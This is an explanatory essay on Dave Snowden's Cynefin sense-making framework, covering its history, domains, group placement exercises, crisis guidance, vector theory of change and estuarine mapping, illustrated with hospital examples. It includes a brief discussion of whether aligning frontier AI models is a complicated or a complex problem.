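# The Cynefin Framework and Complexity-Based Strategy for Advanced AI

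## What is the Cynefin framework?

Cynefin (pronounced kuh-NEV-in) is a framework for deciding how to act. People who use it ask how cause and effect are related in their situation, then choose whether to follow the established procedure, call in experts, try something small and watch, or act at once and think afterwards. A method that works well in one kind of situation can fail badly in another, and managers tend to use their favourite method everywhere. Dave Snowden drew the first versions around 1999, while working on knowledge management at IBM. The word is Welsh and means roughly "habitat". The Cynefin Company, which Snowden founded after he left IBM, defines it more loosely in *The Cynefin Framework* as the many influences on how people think and act that they can never fully understand.

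### From IBM to governments

Knowledge management, which was at its height in the late 1990s, aims to get what some employees know to the colleagues who need it. The dominant theory was the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka's SECI model, which describes how tacit knowledge (what people can do but cannot easily write down) becomes explicit knowledge. Snowden developed Cynefin partly in reaction to it, by his own account in *a forward to a cynefin book*, published by Cognitive Edge (the Cynefin Company's earlier name). He took his first ideas from the I-Space, Max Boisot's model of how knowledge changes as people codify it and make it more abstract. According to Cognitive Edge's *The Origins of Cynefin* (2020), he began by looking at that model's abstraction dimension against the cost of codifying. Another of his histories, the Cynefin Company's *the evolution of cynefin over a decade*, describes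 a 1999 chapter that already had a two-by-two grid, with expert and non-expert on one axis, tacit and explicit on the other, and cause and effect on neither.

Snowden (2002) brought complexity theory, the study of how patterns arise when many parts interact, into the framework in *Complex acts of knowing*. He regards that article as the first version of the framework in its current form (the Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David's Day 2019 (1 of 5)*, 2019). Cynthia Kurtz, a researcher trained in ecology and evolution, moved to IBM's Institute for Knowledge Management in 2001. She and Snowden worked together on a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, before and after the attacks of September 11 (the Cynefin Company's *The Origins of Cynefin* identifies it as Genoa II). Kurtz wrote in *Whose truths are these?* (2011) that whether this work made her a co-creator depends on which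 version of Cynefin one means, since a form of it existed before she arrived.

Kurtz and Snowden gave the fullest early statement of the framework in *The new dynamics of strategy* (2003), which describes several years of work with clients. DARPA paid for some of this work, as did government agencies in Singapore that wanted new ways to support policy-making. The research centre that Snowden had set up inside IBM became independent in July 2004, according to KMWorld's *The Cynefin Centre*. The version most managers know comes from Snowden and Boone's *A Leader’s Framework for Decision Making*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Governments still teach the framework. For example, *Leading in Uncertainty*, a Canada School of Public Service training aid for civil servants, lists the domains with a decision rule for each.

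### Three assumptions

Kurtz and Snowden begin with three assumptions that they think pervade management and policy-making. The assumption of order is that human affairs have relations between cause and effect that can be discovered. Studying what worked in the past therefore yields best practice for the future, and enough study reveals the one right way of doing things. The assumption of rational choice is that people choose so as to avoid pain and gain pleasure, so a manager can steer them by adjusting rewards and penalties and explaining the consequences. The assumption of intentional capability is that when others, such as a rival firm or a foreign state, acquire the means to do something, they intend to do it. People who assume this treat everything others do as deliberate, while accepting that they themselves sometimes do things by accident.

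Kurtz and Snowden accept that each of these holds in some settings, but they object that common decision-making tools are built as if all of them held everywhere.

The assumption of intent best shows what relaxing an assumption means. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy received two letters from Moscow in quick succession, one conciliatory and one hard-line. They made no sense as messages from a single sender, unless the sender wanted to confuse him or gain time. According to Kurtz and Snowden, his administration recognized that the letters had two authors, Khrushchev and the Politburo, only after linguists had studied them. Asking what "the Soviets" had in mind only got in the way of the better question, which was what it meant that two such letters had arrived. Relaxing the assumption of rational choice leads Kurtz and Snowden to propose, in what they call a speculative suggestion,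 moving away from incentive targets and formal budgets, because people will game any explicit system. Relaxing the assumption of order gives the framework itself.

### Order and un-order

In the Cynefin framework, order means that cause and effect are stable and people can know them in advance. The same action brings the same result, the whole is the sum of its parts, and improving the parts improves the whole. Another kind of order emerges without anyone directing it. A programmer can reproduce the flocking of birds with three simple rules for each bird, and termites build elaborate nests by responding to chemical traces. Kurtz and Snowden call this emergent order, or "un-order", with the prefix used as in "undead" to mean something different from order but still a kind of it. In un-order, the whole is never the sum of its parts, and examining the system always changes it a little, so every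 diagnosis is also an intervention.

Kurtz and Snowden give the example of a group of graduates of West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who had to manage a kindergarten's playtime as a final-year assignment. They had time to prepare, so they identified objectives and drew up backup and response plans. They then tried to organise the children's play on rational design principles, and the result was chaos. Afterwards they watched what experienced teachers do. The teachers let the children run fairly free at the start of the session, then stabilise the patterns they like and break up those they don't. The clever ones also arrange the room beforehand so that good patterns are more likely to form. The teachers have aims and intervene, but they don't plan in advance what each child will do.

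It is a good story but weak evidence, since Kurtz and Snowden give no source for it. They take a companion anecdote from the journalist Thomas Stewart, in which a group of US Marines visited the New York Mercantile Exchange in 1995 and, to nobody's surprise, lost to the traders on trading simulators. The traders then visited the Marines' base, played war games against them, and won again. Kurtz and Snowden attribute this to the traders' skill at spotting patterns and nudging them, whereas the Marines had learned to gather data, analyse it and decide, but it is easy to think of other explanations.

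Kurtz and Snowden also warn enthusiasts against seeing complexity everywhere. Most old cities were partly planned and partly grew over time, and most companies have both a formal chain of command and an informal network of trust. They admit that separating order from un-order is artificial, but they do it because the two need to be handled differently.

### The domains and their names

The framework has four named areas and a fifth in the middle. The names have changed often enough to confuse readers of the older papers.

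| Kurtz and Snowden, 2003 | Snowden and Boone, 2007 | Snowden, 2019 | Present name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Simple | Obvious | Clear |
| Knowable | Complicated | Complicated | Complicated |
| Complex | Complex | Complex | Complex |
| Chaos | Chaotic | Chaotic | Chaotic |
| Disorder | Disorder | Disorder | Confusion (aporetic or confused) |

Some of the changes to the domain names were a matter of taste, but Snowden had a reason for the first, which replaced "known" and "knowable" with "simple" and "complicated". The old names describe what somebody knows, whereas "complex" and "chaotic" describe the system, and Snowden, who studied philosophy, came to think that he had confused how things are with how we know them. He later replaced "simple" with "obvious" because a person can act simply in any of the domains. In the Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s Day 2020 (1 of 5)* (2020) he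 proposed "clear", at the urging of Mary Boone, his 2007 co-author, though he worried that four names beginning with C looked contrived. The Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s 2021 (1 of 3)* (2021) confirmed the change. In it, Snowden starts from three basic types of system, ordered, complex and chaotic, which he compares to solid, liquid and gas, and then divides order into clear and complicated. The Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s Day 2019 (2 of 5)* (2019) describes the boundary between clear and complicated as a gradient and the other boundaries as phase shifts.

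Snowden and Boone illustrate the domains with a police department's response to a mass murder. In January 1993 a gunman killed seven people in a restaurant in Palatine, near Chicago. The deputy chief, Walter Gasior, had to calm a panic (chaotic), keep routine police work going (clear), call in experts (complicated) and, over the following weeks, help a frightened town recover its confidence (complex). A hospital deals with much the same mixture in a normal month.

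In the **clear** domain, cause and effect are repeatable and plain to any reasonable person. The decision rule is sense-categorize-respond, which means looking at the facts, deciding which known type of case this is, and applying the established practice. For example, a technician sterilising surgical instruments cleans the tray, runs the cycle laid down for that type of instrument, and checks an indicator that changes colour if the cycle worked. Manuals, checklists and delegation suit the domain, and Kurtz and Snowden call structured techniques mandatory in it. The typical mistake is complacency. Snowden and Boone write that best practice is "by definition, past practice", and a department with ten years of clean results may keep to its procedure after the hospital has bought instruments that the procedure does not suit. They recommend a channel, anonymous if need be, through which staff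 can report that the usual way has stopped working. Executives make a related mistake when they want every issue boiled down to half a page and end up treating many issues as clear that are not.

In the **complicated** domain, cause and effect are just as stable, but finding them takes expertise or analysis, often because they lie far apart in time and space. The rule is sense-analyze-respond. A patient's fever, rash and failing kidneys may baffle the first three doctors, but the illness has a cause, and a specialist's biopsy doesn't change it. Snowden and Boone compare this domain to a Ferrari, which an expert mechanic can take apart and put back together without altering it. Expert panels, fact-finding, scenario planning and controlled experiments all suit this domain. Several good answers may exist, so Snowden speaks of good practice here and keeps "best practice" for the clear domain.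 Kurtz and Snowden add that anything complicated could become clear given enough time and money. People usually don't have enough of either, so they rely on experts and have to trust them.

The typical mistake comes from relying on experts, who are prone to entrained thinking, or habits of mind formed by training and past success. A kidney specialist, for example, may be too quick to diagnose kidney disease. A small error in an assumption can also lead a careful analysis to a false conclusion without anyone noticing the error, and panels of experts can argue without reaching a decision. Snowden and Boone recommend including non-experts, and cite a shoe manufacturer that asked the whole company for design ideas and got one of its best sellers from a security guard.

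**Complex.** Many interacting agents produce patterns that make sense only afterwards. Managers therefore probe, sense and respond. They make small interventions, see which patterns appear, then strengthen the wanted ones and weaken the rest. Suppose the nurses on one ward do not report near misses. Managers can list reasons, such as fear of blame, a consultant who sneers, or a form that takes twenty minutes. All of these may be true, but managers still can't use them to predict what a new reporting scheme will do, because the staff will discuss the scheme, read motives into it, and behave differently partly because somebody is now studying them. The methods that suit this domain bring in more points of view (through stories collected from the staff, open discussion or organised dissent) or set limits within which people can find their own way. Snowden and Boone report that the Plexus Institute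 reduced hospital-acquired infections using positive deviance, a method in which people discuss solutions that already work somewhere inside their own organisation. The resulting changes in behaviour cut the incidence "by as much as 50%". That figure is the top of a range, and the article gives no comparison group or count of hospitals, so the case illustrates the method more than it proves that it works.

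Managers go wrong in the complex domain mainly through impatience. They fall back on command and control, and demand a fail-safe plan with defined outcomes from people who cannot honestly supply one. Snowden and Boone instead recommend experiments that are safe to fail, meaning that the organisation can survive the failure and recover from it. Snowden has since come to prefer the word "probes" to "experiments". Unlike an experiment on a stable system, whose result will still hold next year, a probe changes the system it explores, and its result may not repeat.

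In the **chaotic** domain, no usable relationship between cause and effect is visible, and there is no time to look for one. The rule is act-sense-respond. For example, a motorway crash sends fifty injured people to an emergency department with twelve beds. Somebody takes charge, sends those who can walk to the canteen, clears the corridor, and only then assesses the situation. This domain calls for short, direct orders rather than consultation. In 2021, Snowden described the leader's aim as keeping as many options open as possible, without trying to resolve the whole problem.

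The typical mistake is to keep commanding after the emergency has passed. Snowden and Boone's example is Rudy Giuliani, whose top-down style worked very well in New York on and after September 11, 2001, but drew wide criticism in his ordinary work as mayor. The hospital example needs a qualification because hospitals rehearse for mass casualties. As long as the rehearsed plan works, the first hour looks more like the clear domain than the chaotic one, and chaos starts when the plan no longer covers the situation. In an undated post for the Cynefin Company, Snowden wrote that chaos, as scientists strictly understand it, probably never happens in a human system. In practice, the word covers situations in which the people present can see no pattern to work with.

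**Confusion** is the state of not knowing which domain one is in, and it is hard to recognise from inside. When infections rise on a surgical ward, for example, the head of sterilisation might suspect a lapse in procedure, the microbiologist might want to identify the strain, the senior nurse might think that staff have stopped challenging each other about hand-washing, and the chief executive might want to close the ward that night. Each describes the kind of problem he or she is good at solving. Kurtz and Snowden noticed this in their workshops, and found that the more an issue matters, the harder people pull it towards the domain where they feel most powerful. Snowden and Boone suggest breaking the situation into parts and assigning each part to a domain separately. Snowden's later versions also include a useful form of confusion, called aporetic after the Greek for an impasse, in which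 people deliberately stay with a paradox because it forces them to think differently about where they are.

Readers who find "cause and effect" hard to apply may prefer to distinguish the domains by what holds the people in a system together. Kurtz and Snowden consider the ties between a centre and its members, and those among the members. In the sterilisation unit, the procedure binds each technician tightly, and the technicians hardly need to talk to each other. A diagnostic team has strong ties of both kinds. On the ward, the informal ties among nurses are strong and management's hold on their culture is weak, so patterns form that no manager chose. In the first minutes after the crash, both kinds of tie are weak. The slides in *RSGT2026 Dave Snowden Keynote* (Snowden, 2026) use a later version of this scheme, with rigid constraints in the clear domain, governing constraints in the complicated,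 enabling constraints in the complex, and no effective constraints in the chaotic.

### Why experts cannot forecast the complex domain

Kurtz and Snowden call this difficulty retrospective coherence. Once a pattern has settled, the path that led to it looks logical, but many other patterns could have settled and would have looked just as logical afterwards. If reporting on the ward improves, an inquiry may credit the new head nurse, who thanked people warmly for every report. If reporting collapses, the inquiry may blame the same head nurse, whose thanks made each report feel like a personal favour. Either explanation would be convincing, but neither would have helped much in advance.

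The Pólya urn, a standard example from probability theory that Kurtz and Snowden do not use, shows how this can happen even without people in the system. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls soon settles, and after a thousand draws it barely moves. But the value at which it settles differs from run to run, and every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each run can also be explained afterwards, for example by early blue draws that made blue likelier. Someone who knows the rules can state the odds at the start and forecast well once the share has settled, but cannot predict at the start where a particular urn will settle. The urn is an easy case, because its rules never change and watching it does not alter them.

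In human systems, the sources of a pattern are not open to inspection, so five repetitions do not guarantee a sixth, and looking closely may disturb the pattern. Outside conditions also keep shifting while the people inside adjust to each other, which is why Snowden and Boone say that "hindsight does not lead to foresight". A procedure based on last year's success can therefore fail this year. Expertise can make things worse, because much of an expert's skill relies on patterns that held before. In Kurtz and Snowden's experience, experts are the most conservative people in a group when something radically new comes up.

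This claim is only about particular outcomes, so people can still know a good deal. Kurtz and Snowden think it safe to assume that patterns will form, and that their basic shapes will usually be recognisable even if the details surprise everyone. Snowden told Jim Rutt, in the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 11*, that one can understand the present and map coherent pathways out of it, but cannot define an outcome. The 2003 paper does not provide a test by which an outsider could tell a complex situation from one that nobody has analysed hard enough yet. Kurtz and Snowden write that the value of a sense-making framework lies less in logical argument or empirical verification than in what it does for the people who use it.

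### What this has to do with AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. The 2003 and 2007 papers deal with organisations and governments and do not discuss alignment. Assigning alignment to a Cynefin domain therefore goes beyond them, though the choice of domain would matter a great deal.

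If aligning a frontier model is a complicated problem, there is an answer to find, and the sensible strategy is to gather the right experts and hold the model back until they have finished. The delay is roughly worth it, because what they learn before release will still be true afterwards. If the problem is complex, the behaviour that matters appears only when the model meets millions of users, other software and other models. Months of further analysis are then less useful than they seem, and a developer learns mainly by releasing a little, watching closely and pulling back. A government that saw the problem as complicated would ask for proof of safety before release. One that saw it as complex would care more about monitoring, and about who can withdraw a model and how quickly. Mistaking a complex problem for a complicated one can leave a safety certificate in place for a system that has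 since changed, while the opposite mistake can lead to a public accident that a week of competent analysis would have prevented.

A harder problem is that the framework's advice to probe in the complex domain works only if the probes are safe to fail. A clumsy reporting scheme on a hospital ward loses the managers some goodwill, but they can try something else. If probing a sufficiently capable model could do irreversible harm, then alignment might fit Kurtz and Snowden's description of a complex problem in every respect and still not allow the method they prescribe for it.

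## How is a problem placed in a domain, and how can it move?

Kurtz and Snowden call Cynefin a sense-making framework, and do not want managers to use it to sort problems into labelled boxes. They contrast it with categorization frameworks, such as the two-by-two matrices of management textbooks, where the upper right-hand corner is usually the best place to be and the reader has to work out how to get there. No Cynefin domain is supposed to be better than another, though Kurtz and Snowden are not strictly neutral, since they want to make people more aware of the complex and complicated domains, where they see potential for lasting change. A group builds the framework afresh each time from its own material, and the main benefit they claim is that the members discover their own biases while doing it.

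Many people use the framework to sort problems into categories anyway. The Joint Research Centre (2021), the European Commission's science service, published a field guide to crises based on the framework, *Managing complexity (and chaos) in times of crisis*. In the foreword, its Director General, Stephen Quest, recalls that he used to ask whether a problem was simple, complicated or complex, and adapt his response. He calls this a very superficial use of the toolkit, but says it helped.

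### The placement exercise

Kurtz and Snowden call their group exercise contextualization. For example, the hospital with rising infections on a surgical ward might gather thirty of its staff for a day.

Participants begin by collecting items that bear on the problem, such as events, habits, beliefs, rumours and decisions. The items should be varied and concrete, like "the Tuesday when a nurse saw the surgeon skip the hand gel and said nothing", rather than "poor communication", which everyone already has an opinion about. To get variety, the facilitators give each group different, deliberately vague instructions and keep changing who sits with whom. They may also collect staff stories beforehand, or ask people to turn real anecdotes into fables so that they can be franker about sensitive subjects.

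Another way to find items is alternative history. People tell the story of the ward backwards from the present and mark the turning points at which something small had large effects. They then invent two outcomes, one wonderful and one terrible, that must both seem inconceivable, and work backwards from each until the invented story joins the real one. Working backwards stops people from simply filling in what usually comes next. The actors and forces at the turning points become items. The facilitators write them on hexagonal sticky notes because people tend to cluster hexagons but sort squares into categories.

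Next, before anyone mentions domains, the group discusses the four corners of an empty wall. One corner is for situations where everyone knows the right answer, another for those where an expert could be expected to know it, the third for those that become clear only in retrospect, and the fourth for those with no right answer. The group picks an example for each corner where it can. An infection traced to an expired steriliser pack might go in the first.

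Then people place the remaining notes, still without boundaries. They imagine each note tied to the four corners by elastic bands and place it where it would come to rest. If the bands behave like ideal springs, that spot is the average of the four corners, weighted by how hard each one pulls. A note that all four corners pull equally ends up in the centre. So does a note that only the complex and clear corners pull, equally hard, because those corners are diagonally opposite. The first note may baffle everyone, while the second probably contains two separate problems, but people can't tell them apart by their position on the wall.

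People therefore have to talk while they place the notes. Some similar methods require silence at this stage so that loud members don't dominate, but Kurtz and Snowden found that in silence people watch the boss closely. They prefer to remove large power differences beforehand, for example by having senior and junior staff do the exercise separately and then comparing the results.

The group draws lines only at this stage, marking off the notes that clearly belong to one domain or another. This can leave a large area of confusion in the middle. The group shrinks it by pulling the lines inwards, and has to agree on every move. When a line runs through a note, they split the note into two, three or four. For example, "Infections on the surgical ward" might become "the new instruments need a different cycle", which is complicated, and "nobody corrects a surgeon", which is complex.

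For people who already think in gradients, the facilitators reverse the procedure. The group arranges its items in a line from most to least tractable, then marks where the underlying dynamic seems to change. The facilitators then bend the line into an arch over the framework, with the most tractable end in the clear domain and the least tractable end in the chaotic domain.

Kurtz and Snowden say that nearly every session ended with participants expressing surprise. One group, told to include at least one accident in each invented history, found that those accidents were the only items in its chaotic domain. "We are being complacent, aren't we?" one member said. These accounts come from the people who ran the sessions, and participants' surprise doesn't show that they went on to make better decisions. Still, a domain that is empty except for required items gives a group something fairly concrete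 to notice about itself.

### Why people pull a problem towards their own skills

Groups usually agree about problems in the corners of the framework and disagree about those in the middle, where the signs are weakest and people rely on their preferred way of acting. Kurtz and Snowden describe four types of people. Those who like stable order want to make or enforce rules, experts want to do research and gather data, politicians want to widen their range of contacts, and dictators see an opportunity for absolute control.

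People can pull a problem toward the domain they know best without being dishonest. A microbiologist may have spent twenty years seeing outbreaks that turned out to have a traceable strain, rather than watching how nurses talk to surgeons. The placement also decides whose advice the hospital will follow and probably who gets the money, which would explain why people pull harder on important issues. That is why Kurtz and Snowden consider it a real step when a group works together to shrink the central domain of disorder. They fault the strategy writer Hugh Courtney's scheme of four levels of uncertainty because it has no place for doubt about which level applies. They suspect that people using it drift to whichever level they find most plausible.

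### How problems move

A problem's placement in a domain can go out of date. Kurtz and Snowden describe a slow drift in two directions at once. People who live together develop ideas, order them for convenience, and harden them into tradition, until neglect or accumulated bias brings a breakdown. Meanwhile, people die, change jobs or forget what they knew, newcomers question established patterns, and the young break the rules. Kurtz and Snowden also name ten movements between domains, some of which managers can bring about deliberately.

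| Movement | Path | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric collapse | Clear to chaotic | People in a stable system miss a change until the system breaks |
| Imposition | Chaotic to clear | Someone restores order by force |
| Incremental improvement | Complicated to clear and back, repeatedly | Findings become routine, and inquiry continues |
| Exploration | Complicated to complex | Managers loosen control so that new patterns can form |
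| Just-in-time transfer | Complex to complicated | Managers formalise selected stable patterns when they need them |
| Swarming | Chaotic to complex, then complicated | People gather round several points, and leaders keep the useful patterns |
| Divergence-convergence | Complex to chaotic and back, repeatedly | Disruption of informal groups produces patterns to choose from |
| Entrainment breaking | Complicated to chaotic to complex | A shock disturbs experts' habits of mind |
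| Liberation | Clear to complex to complicated | A bureaucracy lets new ideas and leaders emerge, then adopts some |
| Immunization | Clear to chaotic, briefly | A small disturbance prepares people for a large one |

Collapse matters most for strategy because success helps to cause it. Decision makers miss things that fall outside the pattern they expect until the system breaks. They also explain away awkward facts and punish dissent. Kurtz and Snowden cite Galileo's trial, when the Catholic Church let people assume in their calculations that the earth went round the sun, provided nobody said it actually did. They claim that collapse becomes more likely the longer and more stable the calm, but they offer examples rather than counts. The claim looks too strong as a general law, because some procedures work for decades when nothing relevant changes. A more defensible claim is that a long calm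 leads people to stop checking.

After a collapse, people will accept an order they would previously have refused. But the imposed order becomes rigid in turn and collapses, as in companies that reorganise by industry, then by function, then by industry again. Imposition can still be useful, and Kurtz and Snowden give the examples of a talented teacher who takes control of a frantic classroom and a policeman who calms a panicked crowd.

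Exploration and just-in-time transfer work as a pair. A study of IBM's services division found 50 to 60 official knowledge areas and many tens of thousands of private ones, where people shared what they knew with colleagues they trusted. Allowing the private ones to grow was exploration, and it took trust and careful but unobtrusive monitoring. The official communities could then draw on what the private ones produced when somebody needed it, as a factory takes delivery of parts just before using them. This worked only as long as they didn't disturb the private groups' delicate balance. For example, if a hospital turned its nurses' informal chat into a compulsory weekly report, the nurses would probably stop chatting.

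It is hard to judge when a pattern is stable enough to move from the complex domain to the complicated one, since patterns in the complex domain may not last. The Joint Research Centre's guide therefore adds a transitional zone on the complex side of the boundary, where people repeat and refine a practice before they treat it as settled. The guide treats constant movement between the two domains as the most stable pattern, and recommends moving something to the clear domain only when it is stable enough and the move carries little risk.

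Swarming is a way out of chaos that does not depend on one commander. Kurtz and Snowden imagine a panicked crowd in a burning theatre. Shouting that "the blinking orange lights are above the exit doors" makes more sense than shouting "come towards the back of the theatre", which sends everyone to one place and works only if they know where the back is. In smoke and confusion, they may not. Each person can look around for the lights, and the crowd splits towards several exits without anyone directing it. Kurtz and Snowden call such gathering points attractors. Once people have begun to move, leaders can shift the useful patterns into the complicated domain.

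The theatre is a thought experiment, and its lesson is limited. It calls for swarming, but the policeman example also involves a panicked crowd and calls for imposition. Kurtz and Snowden recommend imposition for partial repairs and for familiar, symmetrical threats, and swarming when the whole system needs to change or the threat comes from an unexpected direction. A plainer test would be whether the people in the crowd can carry out a central order with what they can see and know. The swarming order also works only because somebody fitted lights above the doors before the fire, presumably to follow a building code, which belongs to the clear domain.

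### Rivers, chasms and plateaus

To manage these movements, a group needs to know how it would notice one. Kurtz and Snowden describe three kinds of boundary and ask groups to decide which kind separates their own domains. A boundary may differ by direction or from person to person.

People can cross a **shallow river** boundary at any point, so crossings are hard to control, but they know they have crossed because their feet are wet. For example, a new employee gradually becomes someone who knows the company's inside stories, and everyone can tell. This boundary suits managers who want plenty of exchange and want to see it happen.

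A **deep chasm** is a boundary that people can cross only at bridges, which somebody can build, guard or demolish. A website that requires visitors to register before taking part has this kind of boundary. It suits exchanges too important or too dangerous to leave open.

The **high plateau** is the most dangerous. One of the two authors learned as a mountain rescue volunteer that a plateau is the worst place to get lost. The ground is level and mist is common, so walkers lose their direction and walk off a cliff before they know they have reached the edge. A company in the middle of a restructuring is in much the same position, with groups looking for support and nobody knowing who will survive.

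Kurtz and Snowden distinguish three levels of skill with boundaries: noticing that one has crossed, sensing that one is getting close, and managing the boundary itself. At a river, the lowest level may be enough, since a person who gets wet feet can walk back. At the edge of a plateau it is useless, because a walker who notices the crossing has already fallen. Walkers there need a compass and a rule about when to stop, and they have to settle both in good weather, when neither seems necessary. Organisations in the clear domain are in a similar position, because they can't see the edge in their everyday results. The Joint Research Centre's guide draws the boundary between clear and chaotic as a cliff that people walk off blindly when they trust their rigid procedures too much.

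### What to do when a crisis begins

The field guide covers what to do after the fall. According to Cognitive Edge's *A partnership between the Cynefin Centre and the EU* (2021), Snowden saw the need for a basic guide in 2020, as the scale of the COVID-19 crisis became clear. He wrote it with Alessandro Rancati, a designer at the Joint Research Centre (Snowden and Rancati, 2021). It does not state Commission policy. Snowden and Rancati divide a crisis into four stages: assess it, adapt to it, repurpose what one already has, and transcend it by recording the lessons.

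Snowden and Rancati's first instruction is to set "draconian constraints", meaning hard limits without exceptions that give leaders time to find out what is going on. During the pandemic, governments confined people to their homes and closed borders. But leaders should not make such limits too rigid or keep them too long. Snowden and Rancati compare a sea wall, which holds until a storm exceeds its design and then fails all at once, with a salt marsh, which takes up more land but absorbs the water and changes shape. Some European states moved towards this more flexible approach when they introduced curfews instead of total confinement.

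Leaders should then ask two questions. The first is whether they had thought such an event possible, and the second is whether they have a plan for it and are sure they have read the situation correctly. If both answers are yes, they should follow the plan, mark clearly when the crisis starts and ends, and keep looking for signs that they misread it. If either answer is no, they should treat existing procedures with caution and send small, informal groups to find out what has changed.

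Somebody should keep a journal from the first day. Memory is selective and people reshape it to suit the politics of the moment, so notes made at the time are the best record of why leaders made their decisions. Leaders who want to keep their options open should also avoid large early commitments, which are hard to reverse.

After the first few decisions, the leaders coordinate and leave further decisions to the people who know the local circumstances. The guide recommends crews of four or five people with distinct tasks. One crew, made up of mavericks and troublemakers, looks for the unintended consequences of each decision. Another, drawn from deputies and experienced staff, keeps the ordinary business going.

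Leaders should also collect views from people who have not yet conferred. Snowden and Rancati support this with an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans, the last of which included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. 83% of the radiologists did not see it, and Snowden and Rancati add that those who did changed their minds after talking to the others. Only four people saw the gorilla, so the experiment is a memorable warning but weak evidence for a rule about organisations. The guide's own version of the placement exercise also begins with independent views. A crew puts the challenge in the middle, under "Confused", and each member spends up to ten minutes alone listing possible responses. The crew then discusses which domain each response belongs in, votes on the most realistic, and commits resources to the winner while keeping others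 in reserve or running them in parallel. The exercise places responses rather than the problem because one challenge may have a clear answer, a complicated one and a complex one, and a crisis may have ruled out the first two.

People tend to accept authoritarian measures early in a crisis but less so as time passes, and members of a crisis team grow so close that they can lose touch with everyone else. Snowden and Rancati therefore want the team to disband when the crisis ends, with some ritual to mark the change. *Field guide to managing complexity (and chaos) in times of crisis*, a checklist on the Cynefin.io wiki based on their guide, includes deciding what will trigger the return to normal operation among the first tasks, while leaders are still working out their response.

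## How does strategy work when outcomes cannot be predicted?

After a crisis team disbands, the remaining managers still need a strategy. Most would describe the organisation they want in five or ten years, then work backwards to list what has to happen at each step. Charities and development agencies call the reasoning behind such a list a theory of change. Doyle (2022), in *Change & Complexity*, accepts this method for ordered situations but objects to it in the complex domain, because people respond to each step and so change the conditions that later steps depend on. Managers who concentrate on a distant vision may also miss faint signs of trouble close by. Long-term goals also tend to become metrics, which people learn to game. If a hospital demands fifty near-miss reports a month from a ward, the ward will probably submit fifty, many of them about trivial incidents.

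### A direction instead of a destination

Snowden's alternative is vector theory of change. According to *Vector theory of change* on the Cynefin.io wiki, managers choose a direction, a speed and a level of effort, but not a fixed end point. The reason, according to Snowden and Rancati's crisis guide, is that people who pursue a set goal cannot develop the opportunities that turn up on the way. They recommend "side-casting", or looking for what is possible now, rather than projecting the past forward or reasoning back from a desired future.

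Doyle describes a cycle of four steps. On the ward with the unreported near misses, managers would first find out how things stand. They might use SenseMaker, the Cynefin Company's survey software, to ask staff to tell a short story from recent experience and answer a few questions about what it means. The answers give numbers that can be plotted on a graph, where each point represents a real event as interpreted by the person who lived through it. Suppose that 200 staff each describe a near miss, rate how easy it was to speak up, and say whether anything changed afterwards, and that most of the stories cluster where speaking up was hard and nothing changed.

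Staff then choose a direction by picking out the stories they want more of and those they want fewer of. They also look for adjacent possibles, the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for what a system can reach in one step from its present state. A few stories may already be slightly closer to what staff want. In one, a nurse mentioned a confusing drug label to the pharmacist at the coffee machine, and a new label appeared the next day. Managers can try to get more stories like that one long before everyone in the hospital speaks up.

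In the third step, staff design small interventions themselves. Doyle contrasts this with nudging, in which officials change the setting of a decision so that people tend to choose the option officials prefer. Staff then keep collecting stories, see what has changed, and repeat the cycle.

*Vector theory of change* claims that people find a direction set by stories very hard to game. A convincing story is certainly harder to fake than a number, but staff who learn which stories please managers can still supply them. Like all step-by-step improvement, the method can also lead to a dead end even when every step helps. A hospital might keep making chats with the pharmacist easier and never build the reporting system that would reveal the same bad label on five wards. Nor does the method break completely with end points, because the wiki's own account has the stories moving, over time, towards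 an "ideal point". Managers mainly give up the promise to arrive by a certain date and route.

### Estuarine mapping

To move in any direction, managers need to know what they can change, and Snowden's newer method, estuarine mapping, is meant to help them find out. He explained the name in Amplifying Cognition's *Dave Snowden on abductive reasoning, estuarine mapping, AI and human capability* (2023). A river flows one way, but in an estuary the tide comes back, people can cross only when it turns, sandbanks move daily, and the granite cliffs need checking only every twenty years. He also borrowed from constructor theory, a programme in physics that describes the world in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. In the Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s 2023 2 of 2* (2023), he writes that he does not claim to apply constructor theory to strategy, and that its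 founders might well disagree with what he has done.

A group begins by listing whatever shapes the situation. The Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David's 2023 1 of 2* (2023) divides these items into constraints, which connect or contain things, and constructors, which reliably bring about a change. Snowden's example of a constructor is scrubbing up before an operation, which cleans the hands and also makes a person part of the surgical team. A later version in the wiki's *Estuarine framework* adds actors.

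The group then places each item on a grid by how much time and energy (money, attention and effort) it would take to change. Only relative positions matter, and people place an item regardless of whether they want to change it. As in the placement exercise, they settle disagreements by splitting the item. "Surgeons don't listen to nurses" might become "surgeons leave before the debrief" and "consultants choose their own successors", and a new timetable could fix only the first. Snowden thinks people who are planning what to do next pick evidence that supports their plan, so he has the group finish the map before discussing what to do.

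Next, the group draws three lines, which divide the grid into four areas.

| Area | Items in it | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Top right, past the counterfactual line | Those that would take too much time or energy to change | Works around them and watches for shifts |
| Just inside that line, in the liminal zone | Those that somebody else could change | Asks for permission or help |
| Middle | Those that the group can change | Designs small interventions |
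| Bottom left, inside the vulnerability line | Those that can change fast and unpredictably | Contains the ones with a high impact |

The method sensibly treats the bottom left, where change takes the least effort, as a warning, even though it offers quick wins. A habit that the group can change in a day can also change by accident. In the middle area, the group can remove an item, stabilise it, or make it easier or harder to change. Snowden says that before intervening, one wants "the energy cost of virtue to be less than the energy cost of sin". If the near-miss form takes twenty minutes, for example, managers can replace it with a one-line text message rather than give a speech about safety culture.

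The resulting map records what people believe they have the power to change, and they can be wrong. Snowden reports a few cases in which senior managers, shown the liminal zone, permitted changes because they had not known that staff thought they were restricted. Presumably groups also mark things as impossible to change when nobody has tried to change them. Comparing maps from several groups helps a little. The method was still young when Snowden wrote about it in 2023, and one feature of the grid, an area of negative energy, came from a pen slipping during a workshop in Auckland.

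### How to design a probe

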